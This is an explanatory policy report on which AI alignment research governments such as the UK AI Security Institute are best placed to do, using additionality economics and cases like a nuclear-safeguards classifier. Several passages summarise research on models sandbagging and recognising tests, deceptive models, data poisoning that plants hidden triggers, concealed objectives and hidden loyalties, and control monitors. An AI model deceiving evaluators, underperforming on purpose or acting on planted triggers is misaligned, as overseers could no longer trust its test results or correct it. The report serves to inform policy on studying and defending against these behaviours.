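# Alignment research that only states are positioned to do

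## Who does alignment research, and what a state has that others lack

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They share the field with universities and nonprofits, and since 2023 governments have employed their own researchers. The work is necessary because training differs from ordinary programming. Engineers shape a model's behavior by repeatedly rewarding answers they like, rather than by writing rules for it to follow. What they reward can differ from what they wanted, and the difference may not show until the model encounters a situation that training didn't cover.

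Suppose a company wants a model that tells the truth about whether a large piece of software is secure. During training, a person grades the model's answers. That person cannot read a hundred thousand lines of code, so they give high grades to answers that sound right, which does not necessarily teach the model to be honest. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate to get around this problem. Two copies of the model take opposite sides of a question and attack each other's case. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The judge doesn't have to inspect the whole program. If one debater calls the software safe, the other can point to a particular line, and the judge looks at that line. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, the honest side should win more often, and the model should learn to be honest.

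Nobody yet knows whether exposing the lie is always easier. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes work on the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a case from so many small steps that nobody can say where the flaw is. Building such a case takes polynomial time, which means the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. Refuting it can take exponential time, where the work multiplies with each unit the problem grows. The institute's researchers are optimistic about a fix, though it may hold only under strict assumptions, which they would then try to loosen.

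They also want an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that if training has converged (roughly, if more training would no longer change the model), then some claim about the model must be true, for instance that it answers honestly. But a model that never tries certain kinds of answer during training may settle into the wrong habits, and the proof, which assumes convergence, would then not apply to it. So the researchers also plan experiments to test whether debate improves answers in practice, whether training converges, and whether obfuscated arguments occur outside the theory.

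Evaluation is testing what an AI system can do or tends to do, without necessarily improving it. An evaluator would give the software-checking model some programs with known flaws and count how often it lied about them, whereas debate is meant to stop the lying. Evaluation and alignment research overlap because alignment researchers need tests to find out whether a model behaves as intended.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a weakness in testing that only alignment research can address. One form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms so that its examiners underrate it. The institute's staff list several ways it could happen. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small sample misses it, or only once it has evidence that the date for testing has passed. The concern has some basis in current systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing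 Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article from a small technology outlet, reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85 percent of runs that someone was examining it. Nobody would want to run a test in which rogue behaviour could succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the aim as controlling a model's motivations well enough to prevent such behaviour even in those situations.

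### Who does the work

Developers have the models, the computing power and an obvious reason to want products that follow instructions. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind developed what is now the standard training method, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its outputs. Universities contribute theory and measurement. Writing in *Expert Comment*, Osborne and Barez (2026) at Oxford called for better tools to measure how safe advanced AI systems are. Among nonprofits, Redwood Research in California did much of the early work on AI control, the study of how monitoring and restrictions could keep a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy.

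People and ideas move between these places. Irving left OpenAI for Google DeepMind and later became chief scientist of the UK institute, where debate is again a listed project. Two companies and one government have now pursued the same line of research, so it is hard to classify studies as "state" or "private" by subject alone.

A government AI institute is a state body with technical staff who test and study advanced AI. Three public bodies matter most here, and they differ more than their names suggest.

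The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but this may be out of date, since the House of Commons now has a committee to scrutinise a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's remit is to understand the risks of advanced AI and possible solutions, and to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe. Its 2025 research agenda had eight strands on risk, including cyberattacks, crime and the manipulation of people, and three on solutions: safeguards against misuse, control, and alignment. By that count, alignment is a small part of AISI's work, which is mostly measurement, although some of the risk strands also study whether models are misaligned.

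Ministers told the UK Parliament in 2025 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would test models "wherever they come from" and share the science with allies. The institute has since begun helping to set standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers work out good practice and says the institute does not want to mandate requirements, though it could mandate little anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) covers reports that two leading developers would not give AISI their new models to test.

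The American counterpart also began in November 2023, when the Department of Commerce announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The new remit emphasized voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security, in both American and foreign models, but did not single out alignment.

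The centre now appears to have a third name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely reason is a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Reuters also relayed a report in The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, the science adviser and the national cyber director, to run the centre jointly with his department, and that three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House.

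The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. The office is mainly a regulator. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, helps draw up the code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply, and can evaluate models itself or appoint outside experts to evaluate them. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for not complying. The office uses research to support its supervision and has no in-house alignment programme comparable to AISI's.

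### What a state has that others lack

Many others already do alignment research, but a state differs from them in three ways that could justify doing its own. It lawfully holds secrets, so its cleared researchers can study intelligence on hostile groups and foreign powers that the law keeps from most companies and universities. Its legislature can compel a developer to hand over models, records or information that anyone else would have to ask for. It also has a duty to the public that does not depend on sales or publications, so it can fund a study that would earn a company nothing and a professor little credit.

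A state may have all of these while its research institute has only some. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence authority, and with the wider national security community, and it leaves some of its methods unpublished because the work is sensitive. But a developer can refuse it access. The AI Office has legal powers, but Europe's intelligence services belong to the member states. The public duty also deserves some suspicion, because a public body can have interests of its own even if it has no product to sell. AISI's research agenda opens by placing AI at the heart of the government's plan for economic growth, and a government that hopes for investment from AI companies is not disinterested.

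### Why the need is still open

AISI's leadership believes developers have not yet solved the problem. If they had, these advantages would matter little. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent a four-page letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who cited it before a parliamentary committee the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. That wording comes from the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Faisal quotes a blunter passage, in which the directors write that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

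The directors' worry is partly about timing. Companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, and the directors think that systems improving themselves without human involvement, the end point of this trend, has come much closer in recent months. By Faisal's account, Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published a day after the date of the letter, explains why this matters for safety. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks or test a remedy. Each generation of models would also do more to shape its successor, so a flaw in one model's motives could affect the next, and fewer people would be in a position to notice. The institute's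 staff add that progress could also slow down, and the directors describe themselves as "highly uncertain" that capabilities will outrun oversight.

The letter is a judgement by informed people rather than a new experiment, and a public research body is not neutral when it tells its prime minister that the research problem is large and urgent. But OpenAI, a developer with the opposite incentive, has said much the same. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 statement in which the company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". A company gains little by telling customers that its whole industry is moving too fast for its own safety methods. Since the two agree despite their opposite incentives, it is reasonable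 to treat the problem as unsolved.

The fact that a problem is unsolved does not mean governments should work on it. Plenty of capable people may be working on it already, in which case another team, public or private, adds little. To judge what governments add, we can ask which studies would be missing if they had chosen differently. They might have confined themselves to testing, with state researchers measuring finished models and warning ministers about them while companies, universities and nonprofits looked for remedies such as debate. Or they might have stayed out altogether and left the testing to others as well.

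## What it means for government research to add something

Additionality is economists' term for the part of a result that would be missing without public money. British officials have to estimate it before they spend significant sums, following the Treasury's instructions in the UK government's *Green Book* (2026). They first describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal does not go ahead. In that scenario, companies, charities and other public bodies still pursue their own aims with the budgets they already have. The Treasury calls whatever they would have achieved anyway deadweight, and it does not count as additionality.

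Suppose a government institute spends a year building a test that catches models sandbagging, and a developer's own researchers would have published an equally good test that same spring. The institute's test works, other people use it, and ministers can point to it, but it is still almost entirely deadweight because the developer's test would have provided nearly all the same benefits.

Officials must also look for gains that come at someone else's expense. The Treasury's examples are from regional policy. Displacement occurs when a subsidy draws businesses into one town from the towns around it. Substitution occurs when firms swap one type of worker for another to qualify for a subsidy, without employing more people or producing more. Both can happen in research. An institute that hires a researcher away from a university gains her future work, but the university loses what she would have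 done there. A laboratory that wants a safety grant can relabel work it was already doing.

The Treasury's account of a government loan comes closest to describing the problem with hiring. The loan keeps a business open, and its output is a benefit. But the business also employs workers and occupies premises that other firms, perhaps more productive ones, might have used. The social cost of the loan is what those firms would have produced with them. Strictly, the Treasury counts only effects on UK residents, so a loss to a laboratory in California would matter only as far as it affected them. A loss of alignment research mostly would affect them, since they use the same models.

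### Spending, results and habits

Most studies of additionality concern subsidies, in which the state funds research that companies carry out. The simplest question about a subsidy is how much new research it causes and how much it pays for research that would have happened anyway. *What difference does it make?* (Buisseret, Cameron and Georghiou, 1995) argued that this question was too narrow, because public support can also change how a company does research. Evaluators now distinguish three kinds of additionality, defined in a review of the field, *The Behavioural Additionality Dimension in Innovation Policies* (Antonioli and Marzucchi, 2010).

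Input additionality is research spending that would not have happened without the support. On a strict reading, the company's research has to grow by more than the subsidy paid for. Output additionality covers results, such as papers, patents and prototypes, that would not otherwise exist. Behavioural additionality is a change in how the company does research, such as working with a university for the first time. This last idea is the least settled. Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, found at least four meanings of it in the literature, which differ on whether the change has to persist.

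More research spending does not guarantee more results. *Estimating policy mix effects* (NanaCheraa, Roper and Mole, 2023) found strong evidence that grants raised UK firms' spending on research, but the effect of grants alone on innovation was notably smaller and statistically much weaker. A government that reports higher spending on alignment research may therefore have added less knowledge than the figure suggests.

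The distinction is useful for judging the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI helps to run. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund's backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. SfTI, a public research programme in New Zealand, counts co-funding from others as a possible sign of input additionality, and by that measure the Alignment Project has done well. But if Anthropic would have given the same support to alignment researchers directly, the fund has only rerouted it. Output additionality depends on which projects would have gone ahead without a grant. To assess behavioural additionality, someone would have to find out whether grantees who came from other fields still work on alignment after their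 grants end.

AISI's research on AI control may have changed how the companies themselves behave. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control measures when AISI began studying them, so its researchers had to simulate the defences before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their models have done. If AISI's work led them to do this sooner, that change may be worth more than the papers. Irving does not claim that it did, and Redwood Research was also developing control methods, so nobody can say how much of the credit is AISI's.

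This report is concerned with research that would otherwise be lost, so output additionality matters most. Changes in behaviour count when a study leads developers to do something they would not otherwise have done.

### What "only states can do this" can mean

Someone who says that only a state can do a piece of research may be claiming exclusive capability (nobody else is able to do it), comparative advantage (a state would give up less of its other work to do it than others would) or just neglect (nobody else has done it yet). Each claim needs different evidence.

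Governments have an exclusive capability to do a study if a skilled, well-funded team outside government could not lawfully carry it out. For example, an intelligence agency might learn how a hostile state tries to plant hidden instructions in the data that developers use for training. Researchers with security clearance could then check whether existing detection methods would find those instructions. No university could do this, because it would not be allowed to know what the instructions are. More generally, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says only that government institutes "may also have benefitted" from sensitive information that bodies outside government could not get.

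Even if only a state could do a study that needs a developer's training records, AISI might still be unable to do it, because its researchers are not told how the top models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The question for comparative advantage is who gives up the least other work by doing the study, which can be a different team from the one that would do it best. Suppose that in a year a government team could either run six security tests of AI monitoring systems or write three papers on the theory of debate. A university group could run one test or write two papers. The government team is better at both. But each paper costs it two tests, while a paper costs the university only half a test. More gets done if the university writes the papers and the government runs the tests. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern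 is a common one when one team is well equipped and the other is not.)

Research is neglected if no one else is doing it on a scale that fits its importance. For example, some control methods rely on a person to review code that an AI has written, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in its 2025 research agenda that earlier studies had used language models in place of human reviewers. AISI wanted experiments with real people, and was considering research into how their skills, time and tools affected what they caught. Any university that can recruit programmers could run such an experiment, because it requires no secrets or legal powers. A psychology department used to studying people might well give up less to do it than a government team would. The work was therefore neglected, at least when AISI wrote its agenda, but it was not something only a state could do, and government may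 not have had a comparative advantage in it either.

The hidden-instructions study may add little even though only a state can do it. There is no outside team with which to compare costs, but if an American agency has already done the study and shared the results with London, the question is no longer neglected, and a British version adds little except a check on the American one. The government team in the invented example has a comparative advantage in security tests, but those tests involve nothing secret, and companies may already be running plenty of them.

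If a study is neglected but anyone could carry it out, the government has a reason to fund it, but not yet a reason to employ its own researchers. A grant to a university may be the cheapest way to get the work done. The UK government's own guidance requires officials to compare several ways of reaching an objective before they choose one, so they should not go straight from "nobody is doing this" to "we should do it ourselves". The case for a team inside the state, or at least for outsiders cleared to see its secrets, is much stronger when only the state can do the work.

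### A formula for net addition

A short formula brings these considerations together:

net addition = V(1 − pq) − D

V is the value of the project if the government does it, in any unit that allows comparison with other projects, p is the chance that someone else would do it in time to be useful, and q is the share of V that their version would deliver. Their version might cover fewer models, for example, or they might keep the results to themselves. Without the government, the world could expect to get pqV anyway, which is the deadweight. Subtracting this from V gives the value the government adds, V(1 − pq).

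D is the value of the work that the project displaces, since its researchers and computers could have been used for something else. D should include only work that is lost. If a colleague at the university picks up the work that a new government researcher left behind, D is the value of whatever the colleague cannot replace. D is hard to measure, and much of the argument over government teams is about how large it is.

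The cases below are illustrative, with made-up values. In all of them V is 100 and D is 30.

| Illustrative project | p | q | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody else could or would do it | 0.05 | 1 | 65 |
| Others would very probably do it just as well | 0.9 | 1 | −20 |
| Others would do it a year later; result useful for five years | 1 | 0.8 | −10 |
| Others would do it a year later; result useful for two years | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |

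The project that loses 20 could be excellent research, and it is worth exactly as much as the one that gains 65. It loses 20 because it had a 90 percent chance of happening anyway, so the government's involvement adds only 10 and displaces other work worth 30.

For the delayed projects, other people are certain to do the study, but a year later than the government would, so the government contributes one year of having the result. The table assumes that a result is equally useful each year until a fixed date, and useless after that. If that date is five years away, a year's delay loses a fifth of the value, and others would still deliver 0.8 of it. If it is two years away, the delay loses half. With these numbers, a one-year head start is worth having only if the result will be useful for less than about three years and four months.

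That favours work that is useful only briefly, such as a test designed for the current generation of models. A proof about debate could stay useful for decades, in which case getting it a year sooner would be a small gain. The exception is a result that someone needs before a deadline. If developers are about to train a system that could be dangerous, a proof that arrives a year late may be useless to them, however long it remains true. In that case q is close to zero and the government's version adds close to 70. AISI's directors think that self-improving AI has come much closer in recent months, so they would presumably expect more such deadlines. The same reasoning also applies to D, because the displaced work may have had a deadline too.

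The three claims affect different parts of the formula. Exclusive capability makes p roughly zero. Neglect also makes p low, but only for now, since a grant or a change of fashion could raise it. Comparative advantage mostly lowers D, though it can also lower q if outsiders would do the work less well. None of the claims determines V. A secret study worth 20 that no one else could do would still lose 10 if it displaced work worth 30.

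The formula also treats a second version of a study as worthless once the first exists. That is too harsh when the second team might catch the first team's mistakes.

### What AISI says it looks for

AISI's research agenda lists several factors it weighs when setting priorities. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens. It also looks for solutions to those risks that are "best delivered by a government backed research organisation".

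"Best delivered" is the closest of the three claims to comparative advantage. It implies that others could also deliver the solution, though less well, and it doesn't imply that they have failed to try. But it is looser than comparative advantage because it considers only who is best. In the invented example, the government team wrote more papers than the university, so choosing whoever was best would have given that team the papers as well as the tests. AISI cannot do everything it is good at, so it also needs to ask what it would have to drop.

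The institute makes the claim of neglect in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which sets out what the fund would like to pay for. The agenda says that its funders deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community "currently underrates". The claim fits a grant programme, since neglect is mainly a reason to fund, but it is still the funders' opinion of the field. A count of who was working on each topic would be better evidence.

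When AISI's staff call it unique, they are usually talking about diplomacy and advice rather than research. A 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, calls the institute "uniquely positioned" to mobilise governments. In 2024, Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that there was a great deal of important work AISI was "uniquely able to execute on", and gave the example of its part in winning commitments at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Both claims are plausible, since a nonprofit would struggle to do this, but they do not show that a given alignment study has to happen inside a government.

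In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving has since distinguished between work that is valuable because it happens inside the UK government and work that is valuable because AISI is an independent organisation with talented researchers. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a developer, where researchers have more computing power and closer access to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies have an advantage in work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a complete view of a leading model's internals, but that this advantage, along with company culture and some groupthink, has kept their safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies. He sees no assurance that those strategies will be enough, and wants outside organisations to try others.

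Researchers can work on alignment outside a company without joining a government. Irving, for example, is leaving AISI to start a nonprofit that will work on alignment. If independence and talent are what make a study good, a nonprofit can supply both.

Even so, not all such work at AISI should be counted as deadweight. The formula depends on what others would have done, and a nonprofit that could have existed may never have found the money, staff or computers. AISI may have added a lot simply by being the independent organisation that somebody was willing to fund. But this contribution shrinks as more independent groups appear, whereas a capability that only states have does not depend on the number of nonprofits.

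Irving gives some examples from his own time in government of work that benefits from being done there. In his first days he helped to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, the pledges that came out of the 2024 summit. More recently, AISI's results on Mythos, an Anthropic model, reached ministries in Britain and abroad. A university might have produced the same findings without any minister reading them. In the formula, its q would be lower even though its science was just as good. The evidence for this is mostly Irving's word, since he says that much of the activity happens behind the scenes. Both of his essays also urge readers to apply for jobs at AISI. Still, it is easy to believe that a government listens more readily to its own staff.

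Ministers may have to act quickly on test results for a new model, which is a reason to do the testing inside government. It is harder to see why a proof about debate would gain much from being done there, since its main users would be other researchers and the developers who train models, and they can read it wherever it comes from. The case for doing a study inside government has to rest partly on who needs the results, and on that ground AISI's theoretical alignment work has a weaker claim than its testing.

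### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened if AISI had left a question alone, so a sceptic could say that p and q are guesses, and that anyone can choose them to get the answer they want. The same difficulty arises in much simpler cases. The UK business department's *Estimating the effect of UK direct public support for innovation* drew no conclusions about the smallest firms, partly because a sound comparison was hard to find. Gök thinks that even a sound comparison between two fixed pictures, one with the support and one without, is not enough. He would have evaluators go back to each point where events could have gone differently and follow the path from there. AI research would have a great many such points within a single year.

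But officials rarely need exact values to make a decision. The Treasury tells them to work out a "switching value", the point at which an uncertain figure would change the decision. When V is 100 and D is 30, the switching value of pq is 0.7, so officials only have to judge whether others would probably deliver more or less than 70 percent of the value. Rough evidence can settle that if the likely figure is far from 70 percent.

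Some of the best evidence comes from companies that applied for public money and did not get it. *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies* (Falk 2004) used a survey of applicants to Austria's industrial research fund. The survey asked companies that had never been rejected what they would have done without the money, and asked 421 rejected companies what they actually did. About 22 percent of the rejected companies had carried out the project unchanged, 47 percent had carried out a revised version and 31 percent had cancelled it. Among the companies that had never been rejected, 15, 57 and 28 percent predicted these outcomes. Their predictions about seeking other public support were much less accurate: 61 percent said they would look for it, but only about a quarter of the rejected companies had done so.

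We can estimate p and q quite directly from these answers. More than two thirds of the rejected projects went ahead, though often in reduced form. Of the companies that revised their projects, about 60 percent made them smaller and a similar share took longer over them. If we assume, for illustration, that a revised project was worth half as much as the original, then pq is about 0.45, and a project with a V of 100 and a D of 30 would add about 25. The fund may well have rejected the weaker proposals, which companies would be more willing to drop, so the successful projects could have added less than this estimate suggests.

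Falk's method is more convincing than asking only those who won funding. Polt and Streicher (2005), in *Trying to capture additionality in Framework Programme 5*, used a survey of participants in a large European research programme and found substantial input and behavioural additionality for a majority of them. But people who hope for another grant have a reason to say that the last one made a difference. Statistical comparisons can be much less favourable. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, a study of 43,650 British firms between 1998 and 2012, found that over 85 percent of subsidies went to large, old, research-intensive firms that did no additional research as a result. There are far too few government AI institutes for a similar comparison, but the finding suggests caution about work that large developers have the staff and motive to do themselves.

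AISI could copy Falk by contacting the researchers the Alignment Project turned down and asking what became of their proposals. It could also look at topics for which it offered money and received no good applications. A lack of good applications suggests that the work will not happen without a special effort, so p is low. It might also mean that researchers who know the subject think the question is poor, which would be a reason to lower V.

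Published plans are another sign, and anyone can read them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) uses companies' published research and their incentives to estimate which safety topics they are likely to pursue. It treats whether a particular institution is well placed to do the work as a separate question, so it doesn't confuse neglect with comparative advantage. If three developers have announced work on a topic, p is probably high. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence, because companies don't publish everything and their plans change. When AISI started work on control, no developer had control measures in place. Anyone who concluded that none ever would adopt them would have been wrong within about two years, unless AISI was itself the reason they did.

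If a nonprofit asks to study a model's internals and the developer refuses, the nonprofit cannot do the study at that time. If the developer also refuses AISI, being part of a government is evidently not enough to get access, and the study may need a legal power that AISI lacks. The reason for the refusal matters, though, because a developer that turns away one team for poor security might accept another the following month.

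Finally, governments sometimes stop funding a type of research, and what happens next can help show how much the funding added. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the Alignment Project's first grantees in February 2026. In March, the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect a new round that summer. The AI Security Institute later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. If the companies and charities that supported the first round now pay for the same topics themselves, the fund was adding less than it seemed to, whereas a decline in work on those topics would suggest it was adding more. It will take time to find out, because some of the first grants may still be paying for work.

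Anyone could read all these signs too hopefully, especially an institute judging its own usefulness. The Treasury warns that officials who are too pessimistic about business as usual will make government action look better than it is. It requires them to lower their benefit estimates to correct for optimism, and to plan how they will evaluate a project before they ask for final approval. A research institute could do something similar by writing down, before each study starts, who else might do it and by when. Outsiders could then check a prediction such as "no developer will publish a comparable result before 2028".

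## Research that draws on classified threat knowledge

Only a state could run the hypothetical study of hidden instructions sketched above. The claim that real alignment research resembles it depends on four premises. The state must hold secrets that bear on whether models do what their developers and users intend, and it must be unable to share them with outside researchers. The secrets must change the research itself, not just supply better questions for a test that anyone could have designed. Finally, the state, or the developers it advises, must be able to use the results without revealing the secrets.

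The research agenda of the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of where privileged knowledge enters its work. AISI's staff work out how criminals might use AI, with help from the Home Office, police and national security officials. In one exercise, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for technical help with crimes, reworded them to make a much larger set, and gave them to a range of models. A language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Officials who deal with crime can write better requests, but any competent team could do the other steps.

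Research on models that might escape human control is much closer to alignment than research on misuse is. AISI's staff say they study this risk using techniques from nuclear power and aviation for tracing how a failure could arise, and by talking regularly with developers and other researchers. None of that is secret. But AISI gives no details of its work on dual-use science (research that could also help someone make weapons), so secret knowledge may play a larger part in its research than its staff can disclose. Still, the examples they do give connect privileged knowledge mostly with misuse.

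The premise about sharing is weaker than it looks, because a state can share a secret without publishing it. It can clear outsiders to see the secret or write a version that leaves out the sensitive part. Outsiders may also discover the secret themselves.

Cryptography provides a precedent for this. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted for ordinary commercial use. IBM's designers discovered a powerful attack on ciphers of that type and chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. They kept the attack secret after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, which already knew of it. Academic researchers published the attack in about 1990, and one of the designers, Don Coppersmith, explained the history in 1994. Banks could use the strengthened cipher without learning why it was strong.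 But IBM had found the attack without the NSA's help, so it was never something only a state could know. And because nobody would explain the tables, outsiders spent years suspecting that the NSA had weakened them.

### The nuclear-safeguards classifier

The clearest case of a state using secret knowledge to build an AI safeguard concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear arsenal. They wanted to know whether Claude, Anthropic's model, could give users dangerous technical knowledge.

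The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic each lacked something the other had. NNSA's staff knew what a weapons designer would need to find out and which questions might reveal that someone was designing a weapon. Anthropic's staff did not, and they could not simply hire physicists to rediscover it, because US law restricts information about nuclear weapons design no matter who produces it. Anthropic had the model, engineers who could build a filter, and its users' conversations, which it had to keep private.

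NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. They then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

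Because NNSA could not share its secrets, nor Anthropic its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of prompts it generated from NNSA's examples, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since its only errors were missed weapons queries, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 would have been harmless. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags nearly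 4 percent of harmless prompts would still flag none out of 80 about one time in twenty.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because real attempts are rare. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 comes from somebody trying to build a weapon. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every real attempt.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed the weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, provided enough context to show that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were giving Claude alarming prompts and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic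 reported that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no detection rate.

The test could also measure only how closely the classifier matched NNSA's view of danger, because NNSA supplied the indicators, the example prompts and the verdict on each label. NNSA probably knows more about the danger than anyone else, but nobody without a clearance can check its reasoning.

The case supports much of the argument for secret research. NNSA had relevant knowledge that outsiders could not lawfully obtain, and Anthropic could use the result without learning the secrets behind it. But the government was needed only to supply a list of what to look for and someone qualified to mark the answers. The method was ordinary engineering. NNSA also found a version of its knowledge that it could share, and Anthropic planned to offer the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum,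 an industry body.

### From misuse to alignment

The classifier prevents misuse by people. It does not make Claude more honest or show whether Claude is honest. If a model helps a user with a bomb, it has done what the user intended, and the problem is the user's goal. Arguably the model has failed to do what its *developer* intended, which is also part of alignment, but the classifier does not change the model. It reads the conversation and raises a flag, and it would do the same if the model had refused to help.

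Some of the procedure would carry over to detecting dangerous models. A government that knew the signs of such a model could describe them in a form it could share, and a company could build a detector and test it on artificial examples. False alarms would be a problem for the same reason they are when monitoring for bomb-makers. The target is rare, so even a detector with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than real ones.

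Governments probably don't have the same knowledge advantage in alignment that they have in nuclear weapons. American weapons scientists have studied these weapons for eighty years, mostly in secret. No agency has comparable experience with deceptive models, and the developers, who train the models and observe them daily, usually know more about them than governments do. No law automatically classifies discoveries about deceptive models as soon as they are made. Anyone arguing that alignment research needs classified knowledge therefore has to identify particular secrets and explain what researchers would do differently if they knew them.

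### Foreign tampering and hidden loyalties

A foreign state might tamper with a model's training data. That would cause an alignment failure in the full sense, since the model would then do something its developer never intended. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter in which Budd lists data poisoning by state actors among the threats to American infrastructure, though he does not cite a case.

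Researchers have already published useful work on this threat without needing secret information. In October 2025 Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and AISI, a government institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, and that the number was not noticeably higher for larger models trained on more data. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the trigger only made it produce gibberish.

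An intelligence service might know whether anyone is poisoning training data, whose models they are targeting, and why. Defenders would then know which data to check first. They would need a new method only if the foreign state had found a technique that public researchers had missed, which is possible but not a safe assumption. Cyber defence agencies already publish technical signs of an intrusion without revealing how they learned of it, and they should be able to do the same for poisoned data.

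Someone might also plant a hidden loyalty, so that a model serves its ordinary users well while secretly favouring a particular person, company or state. Published research comes close to this. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code in one situation and insecure code in another, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but could not see its internals or training data, failed.

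American intelligence officials have openly funded some of this research. From 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find ways of detecting behaviour planted in models. Outside teams wrote the detectors, and NIST, the federal standards agency, ran them on models it had kept from the teams and published the scores. The officials evidently thought outsiders could develop the methods without seeing any intelligence.

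But in nearly all of this research, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so nobody can be sure that their detectors would find a loyalty planted by someone with more skill and a strong reason to hide it. Classified intelligence might help with this problem. If an intelligence service had good evidence that a particular foreign model carried such a loyalty, cleared researchers could test their detectors on a real example, and a failure might lead them to look for a different kind of detector. Anyone can download and search an open model, but only the service would know that this one had a hidden loyalty.

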